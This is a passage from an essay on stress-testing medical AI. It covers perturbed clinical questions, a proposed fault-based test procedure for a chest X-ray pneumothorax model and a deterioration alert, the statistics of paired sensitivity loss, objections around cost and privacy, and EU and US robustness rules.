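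- **P2:** extra details that should not affect the answer, such as an unrelated illness.
- **P3:** a misleading or false premise.

A program writes each question, along with a list of points that a good answer should contain, such as the right treatment or waiting time, and dangerous errors that it must avoid. All four versions of the question share the same list, so any change in the score comes from the wording. Sharing one list saves work and requires the designer to keep the medical facts the same in every version.

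Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On the 17 of 92 questions that required a treatment decision, it scored 0.62 on the clear version, 0.60 with irrelevant details added and 0.33 with a false premise. With so few questions, the 0.02 gap could easily be chance, but the drop to 0.33 is too large to dismiss.

The versions differ in kind and not just in strength, so the scores don't show how much vagueness or how many false details a model can tolerate. The fixed list can also undervalue a good answer in P3. If a doctor asks about a drug on the basis of a false claim, the most important part of the reply is the correction, but a list written for the clear question may give no credit for it. Other language models score the answers. Clinicians agreed with their judgements 90% of the time, which is encouraging, but scoring errors could still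 be about as large as the smaller differences between versions.

### One procedure for two models

Suppose a hospital wants to buy two products. One reads bedside chest X-rays and moves those with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the radiologist's queue. The other scores every ward patient each hour and alerts a nurse if the patient is likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. The hospital could combine the proposals as follows.

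**A test suite should state the model's intended use and its worst failure.** For the X-ray model, the worst failure is missing a pneumothorax and leaving the X-ray waiting in the queue. For the alert, it is failing to fire while a patient gets worse.

Test designers should list the faults that staff observe. For the X-ray model, they can find these faults in reject records and graded films. For the alert, they can use feed logs and chart reviews. The same records also give the frequency of each fault.

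**Simulate each fault at the stage where it arises, and compare it with real examples.** The table gives three faults for each model.

| Model | Fault | Where it arises | Simulation | Real examples for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Underexposure | Detector | Noise matched to test exposures, added before resizing | Phantom images at a lower dose |
| X-ray | Rotated patient | Positioning | Projection through a rotated CT scan | A rejected film and its repeat |
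| X-ray | Drain without pneumothorax | Treatment | Edit with a mask that protects the drain | Films taken after treatment has worked |
| Alert | Late results | Laboratory connection | Delay all results in one time window | Records from a past outage |
| Alert | Disconnected monitor | Device feed | Delete all signals from the monitor together | Logged disconnections |
| Alert | Wrong unit | Laboratory message | Convert all of one laboratory's results | A past error that staff corrected |

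The comparison should measure how the model behaves on real and simulated cases rather than how realistic the simulation looks, which was a poor guide in the driving study. If the X-ray model loses 3 points on films of patients who were really rotated and 12 on films with simulated rotation, the simulation is too harsh and the hospital should adjust it.

**Clinicians confirm the label.** Two radiologists read each altered film without seeing the original. If they can't find the pneumothorax, the film moves to the separate test of unreadable images. For the alert, a clinician checks that the altered record still describes a possible patient and that the expected response is still right.

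A test suite should also include real degraded data, such as poor films that radiographers accepted and the records of patients who were on the wards during an outage. Developers should never see this data, because a model trained on simulated faults may have learned to handle only those.

**Evaluators should write down the pass limits before running any tests.** For example, the X-ray model's sensitivity may fall by at most 5 percentage points on faulty films that are still readable. During a six-hour laboratory outage, the alert must still flag at least 90% of the deteriorating patients it would normally flag, and it must notify staff that results are late. Some errors should fail a product regardless of its other scores, just as one catastrophic recommendation fails the whole answer in *GAPS*. By contrast, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (Gu et al., 2025) averages five stress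 tests into one score. This makes models easier to rank, but a good result on one test can hide a failure on another.

The limits have to allow for chance. Suppose that the hospital has $n$ pairs of good and faulty films that show a pneumothorax. The model finds it only on the good film in $b$ pairs and only on the faulty film in $c$ pairs. The loss of sensitivity and its approximate standard error are

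$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs, $b=12$ and $c=4$, the loss is 4 points and the standard error is about 2. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 8 points, so although the estimated loss is below the 5-point limit, the true loss could be above it. If the proportions stayed the same, the hospital would need about 3,000 pairs to bring the upper end of the interval down to 5. Few hospitals have that many real pairs, so most of the pairs have to be simulated, with the real ones used to check the simulation.

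The hospital should repeat the tests after every update. In *MedFM-Robust*, models adapted with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance under perturbation as fully retrained models. A local adjustment could therefore make a product more fragile after it has passed the tests.

### Objections

The most practical objection to this procedure is that it costs more than a generic sweep, which takes an afternoon. It needs radiologists, engineers, chart reviewers and access to the data pipeline. Some of that work is quick. The radiologist who defined the 17 concepts for CoRPA needed less than an hour. A specification also saves effort by leaving out faults that don't occur. But a small hospital couldn't afford the label checks and the real test set for every product it buys. It would need to share the work with other hospitals or rely on tests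 that the vendor has paid for.

A second problem is that faults vary from place to place. Even the two New Zealand departments in the audit of rejected films had very different rates of positioning failure, so a model could pass a suite built in one and do badly in the other. But if every hospital builds its own suite, nobody can compare products across hospitals. The main advantage of a fixed list such as MedMNIST-C is that it allows this comparison.

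A test suite could combine a shared core with local modules. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a similar structure for European standards, in which general standards define the terms and principles, and standards for each field identify the relevant risks. A common repository would hold the tests and benchmarks, and developers could propose additions. For chest X-rays, the core might contain underexposure, rotation and cropped lungs, with public code and a fixed strength for each perturbation. Each hospital would add the faults that occur in its own images and how often they occur, then report the local result next to the core score without averaging the two.

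This compromise works only if the core score helps predict performance on the local modules. Otherwise, comparing models on the core is of little use to a buyer. Several hospitals could test this by running the same ten or twenty models on the core and on their own modules, then checking whether core scores predict the local results better than clean accuracy does.

Privacy is another obstacle because rejected films and outage records are patient data. Editing a film doesn't make it anonymous, since it still shows most of a real patient's chest. The hospital can keep the data, run the tests itself, and publish the code, the fault settings and the total scores. It should withhold results for very small groups, because a result for two patients with a rare disease might identify them. It also needs to label every edited film permanently. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, 152 of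 5,000 generated films passed both the quality check and the detector. Without a record of their origin, a later researcher could mistake such films for real examinations.

A specification may also be incomplete, because it contains only the faults that somebody thought of. It could easily omit one like the vital signs copied from other visits. Xian and colleagues suggest linking specifications to incident reporting, so that a new kind of failure becomes a new test. A generic sweep also helps here, because it takes little effort to run and can find large weaknesses that nobody expected.

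### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the article sets no metrics, test methods or thresholds, leaving these to technical standards. At the time of their 2025 paper, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a general overview of ways to assess neural networks.

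Developers can therefore read the duty very differently, and either a sweep of noise and blur or the procedure above could count as evidence of robustness. The Act does require developers to identify foreseeable risks, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after release. A specification with pass limits would fit these duties well, because it records which faults the developer foresaw and how much loss they considered acceptable.

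An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). In the European Commission's original proposal for the delay, the later date was for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

American rules are no more specific about robustness. Xian and colleagues say the federal health information technology rule, HTI-1, mainly concerns transparency about predictive models and has no detailed robustness requirements. In January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers describe in their applications how they validated the model and how they will monitor its performance after release. A hospital that wants a product to work reliably when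 results arrive late or patients are rotated in images would do best to put the tests and pass limits in the purchase contract.
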